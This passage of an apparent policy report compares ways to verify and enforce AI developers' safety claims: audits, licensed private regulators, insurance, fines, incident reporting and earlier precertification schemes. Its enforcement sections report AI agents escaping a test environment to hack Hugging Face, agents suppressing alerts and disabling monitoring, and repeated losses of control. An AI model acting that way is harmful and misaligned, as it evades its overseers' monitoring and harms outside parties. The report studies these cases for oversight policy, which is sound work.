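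The researchers introduced most of the changes together, so they cannot say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when auditors' pay began to depend on accuracy, which suggests that this change had its own effect. The researchers expect the parts to work best in combination. A factory could still bribe a randomly assigned auditor if nobody repeated the readings, and auditors who expected checks would still want to please clients who could dismiss them. According to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, the regulator made random assignment mandatory in 2015.

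An AI regulator could copy much of Gujarat's scheme by assigning auditors, paying them from a levy on developers and sending a second team to repeat a fifth of their work. Repeat checks would work for hacking tests and for spotting missing signatures, but not for judgements on which auditors have no settled method. Gujarat also had hundreds of factories and, in the first year, 42 audit firms. With only six developers and a handful of qualified auditors, an auditor who annoyed one developer would soon be assigned to it again. Factories in Gujarat also had a reason to care what the auditor wrote, because the regulator could cut off their electricity.

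### Financial auditing after Enron

In American financial auditing, by contrast, the client still pays, but a separate body oversees the auditors. The energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after hiding large debts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts while earning more from advising Enron than from auditing it. The next year Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which requires independent directors, not managers, to choose the auditor and restricts the other services an auditor may sell to its client. The act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which registers audit firms, inspects their work and can fine them. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, wanted Congress to make companies change auditors regularly, but it did not.

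The PCAOB inspects firms with at least 100 listed clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years. Its inspectors pick some audits at random but choose most because they look risky. The inspectors record a serious deficiency when the auditor did not have enough evidence for its opinion, whether or not the accounts were wrong. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) gives the share of inspected audits with such a deficiency at the six largest firms.

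| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| These four combined (the "Big Four") | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

Results elsewhere were worse. Inspectors found problems in 39% of the audits they examined in 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *Mid-tier Auditors Struggle to Shed High Error Rates in US Exams* (2025). Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) puts the figure for audits of brokerage firms at 66% in 2025. Inspectors look for risky audits, so the rate across all audits is probably lower. Even so, more than 20 years after the reform, financial auditors often signed opinions without enough evidence, although their profession is old and has detailed standards. AI auditors lack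 that long experience and have no settled standards to follow.

The sharp fall at the Big Four could mean that audits improved or that inspectors became more lenient. EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. In *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), the Center for Audit Quality, the profession's own association, sees meaningful progress. George Kramer, a lawyer who worked at the PCAOB for 12 years, is sceptical. He calculates in *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) that earlier trends pointed to a rate of 14% to 17%, not 8%, and that chance almost certainly does not explain the difference.

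Meanwhile, the SEC, which oversees the PCAOB, had replaced all but one of its board members. According to Canadian Accountant, an attempt to abolish the PCAOB had also failed, but it then lost 9% of its budget and about 5% of its staff. Audit firms can challenge draft findings in private, so the public cannot know whether the board removed any. Kramer admits that this explanation is speculative, but finds it even more speculative to credit the whole fall to four firms improving at the same time.

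An "auditor of auditors" for AI would face the same difficulty. If it reported fewer bad audits each year, readers would need a way to tell whether its inspections were still thorough. One way would be to plant known faults in the audits it inspects and publish how many it catches.

### Licensed regulators and compulsory insurance

The main proposals for AI differ in who chooses the checker and what a lenient checker stands to lose.

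| Arrangement | Who chooses the checker | What a lenient checker may lose |
|---|---|---|
| ISO certification | The developer | Its accreditation |
| US financial audit | The client's independent directors | Money, if the PCAOB fines it, and its reputation |
| Gujarat's experiment | Researchers, at random | Pay, after a failed check |
| Licensed private regulator | The developer, from a government list | Its licence |
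| Compulsory insurance | The developer, among insurers willing to cover it | Its own money, when it pays claims |

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) proposes that governments set the results they want, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and license several private regulators that can show their methods achieve them. Clark works at Anthropic, which such regulators would oversee. Developers would have to hire one of the regulators but could switch to another. The regulators would compete on cost and convenience, while the threat of losing their licences would keep them from competing on leniency. Hadfield and Clark think that only a profitable market will attract enough engineers and investment for oversight methods to keep up with AI.

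For example, to reduce the risk that criminals use AI to make biological weapons, a government would set a date by which every frontier developer must have a contract with a licensed testing company. A group of experts would grant licences to companies whose tests justify high confidence that a model gives such criminals no significant help. At first the experts would have to judge what "high confidence" requires, and they would add more exact measures as they learned.

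A developer may still look for the most lenient regulator on the list. Hadfield and Clark recognise this danger, but argue that a government would have to watch perhaps five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 companies, and that competitors would have a reason to expose a regulator that cheats. Their argument is stronger for self-driving cars, where officials can count accidents, than for biological weapons, where years without an attack may mean only that nobody tried. Frontier AI may also have too few developers to keep several regulators in business. Hadfield and Clark accept that a market needs enough customers, and that their model cannot make an unwilling government enforce its rules. They cite the credit-rating agencies, which had no formal government oversight when they misjudged risky securities before the 2008 financial crisis.

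A government could assign the private regulators at random, as in Gujarat, but that would weaken the competition the proposal depends on. The government might preserve some competition by giving more work to the regulators that did best in repeated checks.

Several legislatures have considered a similar idea, the independent verification organisation, a private body that government licenses to check developers against public safety goals. Weil (2026) describes their progress in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. Connecticut has passed a law for a trial with up to five such bodies, whose certificates would help a company in court but not fully protect it. A bill in the US House, the FRONTIER Act, would require the largest developers to hire one. A Californian bill would have shielded certified developers from lawsuits, but it failed.

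Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes the model and takes no corporate donations, presents the case for it in *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance*. It expects competition to keep improving the tests, but concedes that the market has not yet appeared at scale because few companies want to buy verification and investors hesitate to fund it. A law can create demand before there are enough experts to meet it. Bramwell (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, complains that the state's new law requires audits from a profession that does not exist. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than the public.

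Weil, a law professor, expects competition to make the verifiers more lenient, because developers would choose and pay them. A shield against lawsuits would make this worse by giving developers a reason to do only what earns the certificate. Weil does not think licensing solves the problem either. To catch lenient verifiers, a government would need technical experts, and its lack of them was the reason for using private verifiers. Hadfield and Clark would reply that it needs fewer experts, but they agree that it needs some.

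Weil would instead require developers to carry liability insurance. Suppose an insurer covers a developer for up to $1 billion and estimates a 2% chance each year of having to pay it all. It needs an annual premium of at least $20 million to break even. If better security would halve the risk, the insurer can offer a discount of up to $10 million, which gives the developer a reason to improve its security. The insurer also has a reason to estimate the risk accurately, since it loses money on claims if its estimate is too low and loses the customer if it is too high. Insurers could hire the same specialists that a verifier would, and make cover conditional on developers fixing the problems they find.

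Fire insurers backed the laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 because they paid when faulty electrical equipment burned down buildings. Manufacturers now pay for its tests, and Weil thinks this works because the people who buy the products are usually the ones at risk. AI can hurt people who never bought it, so customers' demand for safety will be too weak.

Weil argues that insurers can price AI without a history of losses, which some doubt, because they covered the first satellites and nuclear reactors without one. Weil adds that insurers can charge more when a developer's systems are hard to evaluate. Others object that models change too quickly to insure, and Weil replies that policies run for a year and a new training run could trigger a fresh assessment.

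These replies are persuasive for accidents that lead to claims. But an insurer pays only for harm that someone can prove in court. If a hospital's model misses a tumour, the patient may never learn that software was involved. Insurers could therefore price data breaches well and take little interest in missed diagnoses.

Catastrophes are even harder to handle through insurance. If an AI system caused $1 trillion of damage, the insurer in the example would still pay only $1 billion, so its premium would reflect a thousandth of the loss. Weil accepts that for such risks an insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor. One proposed addition is to make all frontier developers share the cost of a disaster that any one of them causes, as American nuclear operators do. Another is to make insurers disclose their risk assessments and hold them responsible for false ones. Weil would also keep government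 oversight for dangers that premiums don't reflect, which would again require the government to have its own experts.

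## Fines and other penalties

Experts and auditors can find out that a developer cut corners, but a company that cares only about money will ignore them unless penalties make cutting corners cost it something. Penalties also help the hospital, which can't tell whether a developer is honest. It can still give a safety statement some credit if making a false one would cost the developer more than it could earn by lying.

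The economist Gary Becker worked out how large a fine has to be in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). Let g be the company's gain from breaking a rule, F the fine, and p the chance that the company has to pay it. A company that weighs only money will obey the rule if

p × F ≥ g.

Suppose a developer could earn an extra $50 million by skipping a month of safety tests and launching early, with a 10% chance of being fined for it. The fine would have to be at least $500 million to deter the developer. A $50 million fine would deter only a company that was certain to pay it.

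The 10% is the combined chance of discovery, proof and a fine. It could come from a 50% chance that someone notices the missing tests, a 40% chance that a regulator can then prove they are missing, and a 50% chance that a court then imposes the fine. Lowering any of these chances reduces the expected penalty, as a smaller fine would.

Some laws cap fines at a fixed sum and others at a share of turnover. For a developer with a turnover of $50 billion, a cap of 1% of turnover would allow a fine of up to $500 million, which can be far more than a fixed cap allows.

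| | Cap of $1 million | Cap of 3% of turnover |
|---|---|---|
| Highest fine | $1 million | $1.5 billion |
| Largest gain it deters if p is 10% | $100,000 | $150 million |
| Value of p needed to deter a gain of $50 million | None is high enough | 3.3% |

These are maximum fines, and regulators seldom impose them. If the developer expects a fine of one tenth of the larger maximum, a 10% chance of having to pay it deters only violations that would gain the developer up to $15 million.

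Becker's formula also treats a rare, huge fine as equal to a frequent, modest one, which criminologists doubt. Daniel Nagin's review *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) found much better evidence that people respond to the chance of being caught than to the severity of the punishment. Companies may weigh penalties more rationally than individual offenders do, but a manager who expects to change jobs in two years may discount a fine that might arrive in five.

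### What the laws punish

The White House accord sets no penalties, so only legislation and the courts can make a developer pay. The main laws differ most in the size of their fines.

| Law | Punishable failures | Highest fine | Who enforces it | In force from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Breaking the Act's duties, giving misleading information, refusing access to a model, ignoring an order | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission, through its AI Office | 2 August 2026 |
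| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Breaking duties such as Article 17; misleading the authorities | 3% or €15 million; for misleading information, 1% or €7.5 million | Mostly national authorities | 2 December 2027 for standalone systems |
| California's SB 53 | Not publishing required documents, making misleading statements, not reporting incidents, breaking one's own safety framework | $1 million per violation | State attorney general, in court | 1 January 2026 |
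| New York's RAISE Act | Similar failures | $1 million, or $3 million for later violations | State attorney general, in court | 1 January 2027 |

Illinois has a similar law that also takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028 it requires annual audits, which adds another duty that developers can breach. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, compares the three state laws and argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. All three laws focus on the largest developers. The EU's high-risk rules would be more likely to apply to a small company that sells the hospital a diagnostic tool built on someone else's model, if the company sells in Europe.

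Amendments to California's bill cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and exempted misleading statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith, according to an analysis by the California Assembly. With a 10% chance of having to pay, even a $10 million fine would have deterred a company only if it stood to gain less than $1 million from the violation. The cap applies to each violation, so a court could impose more by counting each skipped test separately, but it would need to find 500 violations to reach the $500 million in the example.

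Most of these fines are for breaking procedures or making false statements. Under section 22757.15 of California's Business and Professions Code, which contains SB 53's penalties, a developer pays a fine if it violates its own framework, misleads the public, or fails to publish or report what the law requires. It does not owe a fine merely because its model hurt someone. Victims have to seek compensation for that harm in ordinary lawsuits.

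Fines for false statements give the hospital more reason to believe the developer's documents, and fines for breaking procedures make it more likely that staff ran the tests those documents describe. Only a penalty for harm gives the developer a reason to look for flaws that no rule mentions, such as a drug interaction that its model keeps missing. That penalty is also the slowest of the three, because the harm must happen first, and then someone must prove what caused it.

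Fining developers for breaking their own frameworks also gives them a reason to write vaguer promises, because violations of exact promises are easier to prove. A regulator can counter this only if it has the power to reject frameworks that are too vague.

### What regulators have done so far

The European Commission gained its powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate a model, restrict its access to the market and impose fines (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. These requests are its main known use of the new powers, and it has announced no fine. In October, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026)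 presented the recent incidents at AI companies as the first real test of the rules.

In the best known of those incidents, in July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes hundreds of agents working together for about two and a half days. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

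California's new law, SB 53, was little use against the hack. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the state did not consider the hack serious enough to meet the law's reporting threshold. A developer must report a loss of control over a model if it kills or injures someone. It must also report a model that deceives it in a way that shows a greater risk of catastrophe. The Assembly's analysis shows that legislators had deliberately narrowed some reporting categories to incidents that cause harm. A month after the attack, OpenAI itself asked California to strengthen the law, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*.

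An earlier complaint concerned SB 53 directly. In February, Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, had accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. The framework called for special safeguards on models with a high cybersecurity risk, and the group said OpenAI appeared to have released this one without them. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It conceded that the wording was ambiguous and said it had tried to clarify the meaning in the report released with the model. The complaint has led to no known penalty. The dispute shows how ambiguous wording can protect a company even when the law requires it to follow its framework.

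The attorney general has instead turned to older and broader laws. The November complaint against OpenAI cites California's statutes on unfair competition and public nuisance. It alleges that OpenAI promised secure test environments and constant monitoring but knowingly tested dangerous models without enough of either. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that the state wants a judge to order changes and make the company give up any profits from the practices. OpenAI answered that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI company has found, and pointed to the technical reports and stronger safeguards it had introduced since the attack.

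Other plaintiffs have also relied on general law. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes coordinated suits that eight states filed in October. These mostly concern ordinary users and include claims that ChatGPT harmed children and gave dangerous medical advice. Only the attorney general can sue for a penalty under SB 53, so four nonprofits that sued five developers in November used the unfair competition law. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) asks for court orders rather than damages.

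General laws cover conduct that lawmakers did not foresee when writing specialised ones, and can carry heavier penalties. But a developer can't easily know in advance when an AI experiment counts as a "public nuisance". Courts may take years to decide, and in the meantime a company can learn little about what to do differently.

### Raising the chance of detection

If the developer in the first example had a 40% chance of paying rather than 10%, the necessary fine would fall from $500 million to $125 million. Better detection therefore makes moderate fines useful, and regulators have three main ways to improve detection.

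Some laws require developers to report incidents. SB 53 gives them 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York will allow 72 hours. The EU requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents without undue delay. Failing to report is a separate offence, so a company that hides an accident risks a second penalty.

The duty to report AI incidents works only if it covers the right events and someone enforces it. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face attack was reportable under European law but future incidents may not be. The European Commission could not yet enforce the duty at the time of the attack. Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company's blog post (Gao, 2026, in the Chinese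 business news outlet Yicai).

Reports also have to contain enough evidence for someone to establish what went wrong. LaRoche (2026) notes in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that the state laws require developers to report incidents but do not specify what investigation must follow or what evidence developers must keep. If a developer deletes its agents' logs after a month, an investigator who arrives in the second month may know that an attack took place but be unable to prove that anyone was careless.

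Employees can report what their company hides. Suppose 20 people know that managers skipped a test, and each independently has a 2% chance of telling the authorities. The chance that at least one of them reports it is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. If the law protects only five of them and the rest stay silent, the chance falls to about 10%. The number of people a law protects can therefore matter as much as how well it protects each one.

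SB 53 protects employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of serious incidents. The Assembly's analysis notes that amendments removed protection for contractors, who do much of the testing at some companies. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises these late changes for narrowing who qualifies. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue, but a successful plaintiff gets only a court order and legal fees, according to the legal blog Regulatory Oversight (2025). By comparison, the US markets regulator pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects in large cases. An AI engineer with valuable shares in the company could lose much more by speaking out than a court order would restore.

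The EU has opened a confidential channel for people who work with AI developers. Gao describes this channel and two others, one for complaints from the public and one for companies that build on a developer's model. The last could be the most productive, because these companies use the model every day and have a commercial reason to complain when its documentation is wrong.

EU regulators can also inspect developers by demanding documents and access to a model, but the unit that evaluates models has a staff of 36, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). That may be enough to examine a handful of frontier developers one at a time, but it would not be enough for the thousands of providers of high-risk systems, which national authorities mainly inspect. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission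 which office would be their main point of contact.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes SB 53 as a bargain of this kind. The state trusts companies to design their own safety practices, because they have most of the expertise, and checks what they say. For now, the state trusts more than it checks, and the report concludes that California still has to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and make sure it hears enough about serious incidents.

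### Escalating from a warning to a ban

A regulator that imposes its largest fine for every mistake will make cooperative companies defensive, but one that only gives advice encourages others to ignore it. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed starting with persuasion and escalating only if the company fails to respond. They drew this as a pyramid in which most cases end at the wide base, with a conversation or a warning letter. The higher levels are civil fines, then criminal penalties, and finally the loss of the licence to operate. If the company starts to cooperate, the regulator moves back down.

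Milder measures such as warnings work because companies know that harsher penalties could follow. A regulator that can credibly threaten its most severe penalty should therefore rarely need to impose it.

American officials have followed roughly this path with OpenAI. In the *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), sent two weeks after OpenAI disclosed the attack, state attorneys general warned the company that it might have broken consumer-protection and data-privacy laws. California opened a formal investigation in August, and at the end of September its attorney general's office announced a subpoena in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The state sued in November. According to its complaint, OpenAI had responded to the state's subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages. California had moved faster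 against xAI, which makes the model Grok. It announced an investigation in January and, later the same week, sent a letter demanding an end to sexual deepfakes of real people (*Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*, 2026).

Under SB 53 alone, California's only penalty is a fine of at most $1 million, and the state has no licence to withdraw. The EU can escalate through more steps. The Commission can request information, examine the model, accept binding commitments from the developer, order changes, impose a fine and, as a last resort, order the developer to withdraw the model.

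The approach assumes that the regulator and the company will deal with each other many times. A company that expects only a warning for its first offence can commit one offence without penalty, which matters little for a late report but a great deal for a release that could cause a catastrophe. Under Ayres and Braithwaite's scheme, the regulator can address this if it is willing to skip the lower steps for deliberate lies and grave dangers. It must then be able to tell a lie from a mistake, which again depends on investigators who understand the technology.

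Some of the upper steps would cost a developer more than any fine. If $10 billion of our developer's $50 billion in annual sales comes from the EU, a 60-day ban there would cost it about $1.6 billion, slightly more than the maximum fine. A ban would also take the model away from hospitals that rely on it, so a regulator may hesitate to impose one. The threat is more believable if hospitals keep a second supplier.

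Private parties can impose penalties too. A certifier can withdraw a certificate, and a hospital's contract can let it leave without charge if the developer misstated a test result. The hospital would need to prove the misstatement but would not need a regulator. Losing a single customer hardly matters to a large developer, but losing a certificate could make it lose many customers at once if their purchasing rules require one.

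Penalties can also fall on individuals. Since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, chief executives of listed American companies have had to certify their companies' accounts personally, and one who wilfully certifies false accounts faces up to 20 years in prison. The company can pay a fine on the executive's behalf, but the executive has to serve any prison sentence personally. Requiring similar certification of safety reports would give the executive who approves a launch a strong reason to read them. It might also encourage executives to rely more on lawyers, or to avoid learning anything that would make signing risky. Florida has already tried to use existing law against an individual, in a *Complaint* (2026) by the state Attorney General's Office that names OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant alongside the company. According to ConsumerAffairs (2026), the state had opened a criminal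 investigation of OpenAI in April, after allegations that a man accused of a mass shooting had sought information from ChatGPT beforehand.

### What penalties cannot deter

A company cannot pay more than it owns. Steven Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) showed that this gives firms too little reason to prevent very large harms. Suppose a developer with assets of $20 billion has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion a year, but the developer's own expected loss is only $20 million. It would therefore not spend $100 million a year on a safeguard that removed the risk, although the safeguard would save society ten times that amount.

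Raising the penalty does not deter a company that would already lose everything. In other work, Shavell proposed regulating conduct before any harm occurs. A fine for skipping a required safeguard can be far smaller than the harm from a catastrophe and still deter the company, as long as the fine exceeds what the company saves by skipping the safeguard and the company expects to pay it. Compulsory insurance also helps, up to the limit of the policy. But regulators can require a safeguard only if they know which one works, and nobody yet knows that for some of the worst risks from AI.

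Companies may also come to see a fine as the price of breaking a rule. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini tested this idea with parents at ten Israeli day-care centres in *A Fine Is a Price* (2000). When six of the centres began to fine parents who collected their children late, about twice as many parents came late as before, and they kept doing so after the fine ended. Parents seem to have stopped seeing punctuality as an obligation to the teachers and started seeing extra time as something they could buy. The fine was small, so the study does not show that a fine of $1.5 billion would backfire. But a large company can absorb even a very large fine, as Facebook did when it paid $5 billion in 2019 for breaking an earlier privacy order.

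Legislators can make a fine harder to treat as a price by scaling it to turnover, raising it for repeat offences or also taking away the profit from the offence. California took the last approach when it demanded that OpenAI give up its gains. This reduces the offender's gain, g in Becker's terms, so even a moderate additional fine can deter.

No penalty can make a developer remove a flaw that nobody could have found. The Commission may fine the developer of a general-purpose model only for intentional or negligent breaches, so it cannot fine one that tested carefully but missed an obscure flaw. That seems fair, but it means the threat of a fine does not protect the hospital from such flaws. Legislators could make even careful developers pay for harm their models cause. Developers would then have a reason to invent better tests, and perhaps to keep their models out of uses where a mistake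 could kill. They still could not find flaws that no available test reveals, and some useful medical tools might never reach the market.

The threat of punishment may also discourage companies from looking for problems or reporting them. Suppose a developer discovers a breach that would bring a $20 million fine if reported, and the authorities have a 10% chance of finding it otherwise. Staying silent has the lower expected cost unless the fine for concealment is more than $200 million. If the fine is the same whether or not the developer reports the breach, staying silent has the lower expected cost whenever detection is uncertain.

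OpenAI reported in October that agents working inside the company could suppress alerts and switch off monitoring, and it later published research showing that more capable models are harder to supervise. Boone notes that the attorney general cited both disclosures in the suit. Another developer could conclude that publishing such findings is dangerous. The state would reply that OpenAI disclosed too little, because it admitted to more than 80 losses of control during testing but refused to give full details.

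Aviation encourages honest reporting by separating it from punishment. American pilots who promptly report an unintentional mistake to a confidential system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty for it, though the protection does not extend to crimes or accidents. The EU's rules for high-risk AI systems offer weaker protection. When authorities set a fine, they must consider whether the company reported its own breach. California protects companies by exempting their incident reports from public records requests, and the law firm ZwillGen notes that from January 2027 the state must publish only anonymised, combined information about them. This may persuade developers to report more, but a hospital reading the summary won't learn which developers had the incidents.

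## Earlier attempts to approve the producer instead of the product

Regulators of medical software, aircraft, breast implants and online privacy have all let confidence in a producer replace some of the checks on its products, and have run into different problems in each case.

### Medical software

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) usually reviews a moderate-risk medical device before it goes on sale. Most makers have to show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. This process suits hardware better than software, because software companies change their products every few weeks or months. In 2017 the agency launched a pilot called precertification, in which it would examine the company first. If the company had a "culture of quality and organizational excellence", the FDA would take part of the case for its products on trust. Under the plan in the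 FDA's *Software Precertification Program* (2019), a precertified company could sell its lower-risk software without prior review and would get a shorter review for the rest. The plan could cover software that used AI.

Nine companies took part, including Apple, Fitbit and Johnson & Johnson, according to MedTech Dive. The FDA stopped at nine because a federal agency needs approval from the White House budget office to ask ten or more people or companies the same questions.

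The FDA described the format of the appraisals in a 2019 progress report. Each took three or four days, and the team included experts in software, clinical practice, product reviews, compliance and business operations. The appraisers looked for excellence in product quality, patient safety, clinical responsibility, cybersecurity and "proactive culture", which meant watching for problems and learning from them. They asked staff to demonstrate their work on real products and to show with measurements that it was effective, whereas an auditor would have checked whether staff followed the company's procedures. For example, a company might show how many defects customers had reported after each release and how quickly engineers had fixed them.

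The company chose which of its business units to put forward for appraisal. A merger, a reorganisation, a move into a new field of medicine or repeated problems with patients could trigger another appraisal.

The FDA found such measurements more informative than a company's written procedures, and it collected 250 indicators and measures that companies might use. But it had not set criteria at the start, to avoid constraining the design, and the first appraisals gave results too vague to support a decision about a product.

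The FDA then tested whether appraisals could replace part of a product review. For the retrospective test, staff shortened applications that the agency had already reviewed and added a mock appraisal summary, based on visits to the pilot companies and public comments. Experienced reviewers then judged whether they could reach a decision from this material.

In 2019 the FDA reported that they generally could. Its final report, *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022), is less favourable. High-level summaries had left reviewers with more questions than answers, especially those with no first-hand experience of an appraisal. The FDA concluded that reviewers should get either a brief statement that the company was precertified, whose basis they would not be expected to check, or a detailed report that they could examine closely.

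A summary would frustrate a reviewer because a phrase like "robust testing" doesn't explain what the tests were or whether they suit this product. A brief statement leaves that judgement to the appraisers. A detailed report would answer these questions, but Lenz (2022) points out in *FDA’s Pre-Cert Pilot Ends. Will there be a Sequel?* that writing one could be as much work as preparing the software document it was meant to replace.

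The retrospective test also could not show whether a company with a good appraisal went on to make a good product, because the mock summary drew on the practices of the pilot companies in general.

Companies about to submit new products volunteered for the prospective test. The FDA compared its normal review with a review of a mock package that drew on the company's appraisal, but based its decision on the normal review alone. The FDA's *Developing the Software Precertification Program* (2020) describes the results up to September 2020. Reviewers still needed the documents that connected a product's intended use to its clinical evidence and performance. The information they needed from the software documents the FDA had held back varied, and the agency could not yet explain why.

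The FDA ended the pilot in September 2022. It had found that appraisals could not replace reviews of clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk devices, and it could not yet identify even low-risk devices for which an appraisal alone would be enough.

The agency also concluded that it needed a new law. Under its existing powers, it could formally try the approach only on novel types of device, and the nine participating companies produced few of those. When the FDA authorises a novel device, it sets conditions that also apply to later equivalent devices, whoever makes them, so conditions designed for a precertified company would have applied to companies that nobody had appraised. The FDA also could not make participants provide any information that the law did not already require.

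The lawyer Bradley Merrill Thompson had warned the FDA for years that it lacked the necessary powers. He told Al-Faruque (2022), in *FDA acknowledges shortcomings of Pre-Cert pilot in report*, that the agency had wasted time and resources on the scheme. Al-Faruque adds that appraisals would have favoured established companies over start-ups, which have less of a record to show. In *Digital Health Precertification*, Steve Silverman, a former head of device compliance at the FDA, argues that the idea still deserves a second look and more support from Congress. A new law could remove the legal obstacles, but reviewers would still need evidence that each product worked.

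Congress made a narrower change in 2022. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), a maker can now include in its application a plan for future changes and how it will assess them. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without applying again. This accommodates the speed of software development, but the FDA still reviews the product and the plan for changing it.

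The radiology company Harrison.ai revived the idea of relying on the developer in October 2025, when it petitioned the FDA to let companies that had already had one AI product cleared sell certain others without a new application, provided that they monitored them after release, as Carey reports in *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI*. The FDA refused in April 2026, after reviewing several years of clearances for one category of software that helps radiologists read images. It had put every one of those applications on hold at some point, in each case partly because of problems with the performance tests or their results. Many of the applicants had already had a similar product cleared, according to Carey in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*. Their earlier clearances had not ensured that they would test the next product properly, although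 a hold does not prove that a product is bad.

In August 2026 the FDA asked for comments on how it should assess medical devices that use generative AI. It is considering an approach inspired by how doctors are trained and examined, in which a device would first take standard tests and then show that it works in clinical conditions. The FDA would evaluate the finished device that people use (Lenz, 2026, *Regulating a Moving Target*). The developer of the underlying model could file information about it with the agency. Filing would not authorise the model for any medical purpose, and the company selling the device would still have to show that the device was safe and effective (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026).

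### Aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify a new airliner before an American airline can fly passengers in it. The agency has too few engineers to check everything, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to do part of the work on its behalf. About 1,500 people did this at Boeing. Passengers therefore had to trust these employees to reject their employer's designs if they broke the rules.

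A much smaller FAA office supervised Boeing's delegated staff, chose which tasks to delegate and could take them back. The Department of Transportation's inspector general found in 2021 that the office's engineers had trouble balancing this supervision with their own certification work. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the delegated staff who replied said they had perceived undue pressure.

In March 2017 the FAA certified the 737 MAX, the latest version of an airliner that dated from 1967. The MAX had larger engines, which changed how it handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated it was too high. MCAS relied on a single sensor, and if that sensor failed, the software could push the nose down repeatedly while the pilots tried to raise it. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise the fault and react within seconds, but one of its test pilots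 had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and judged the outcome catastrophic.

A Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia less than five months later, killing all 346 people on the two planes. After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that the fault could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed it. The agency still let the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on the software.

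The inspector general's auditors found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. But the FAA's guidance did not adequately cover new technology in an old model, and the agency did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The auditors also found that the system did not ensure that Boeing's delegated staff were independent enough.

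The Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure were harsher in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). They accused the FAA of "regulatory capture", meaning it had come to serve the industry it was supposed to oversee. Boeing and the FAA had suggested that the aircraft complied with the rules. The staff replied that if a compliant aircraft could crash twice in five months, the rules needed fixing. One party wrote the report, but it drew on an estimated 600,000 pages of records, and the inspector general's more cautious audit supports its concern about independence.

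Some Boeing employees may also have misled the regulator. To settle a criminal charge in 2021, the company admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. A jury later acquitted the only one who stood trial.

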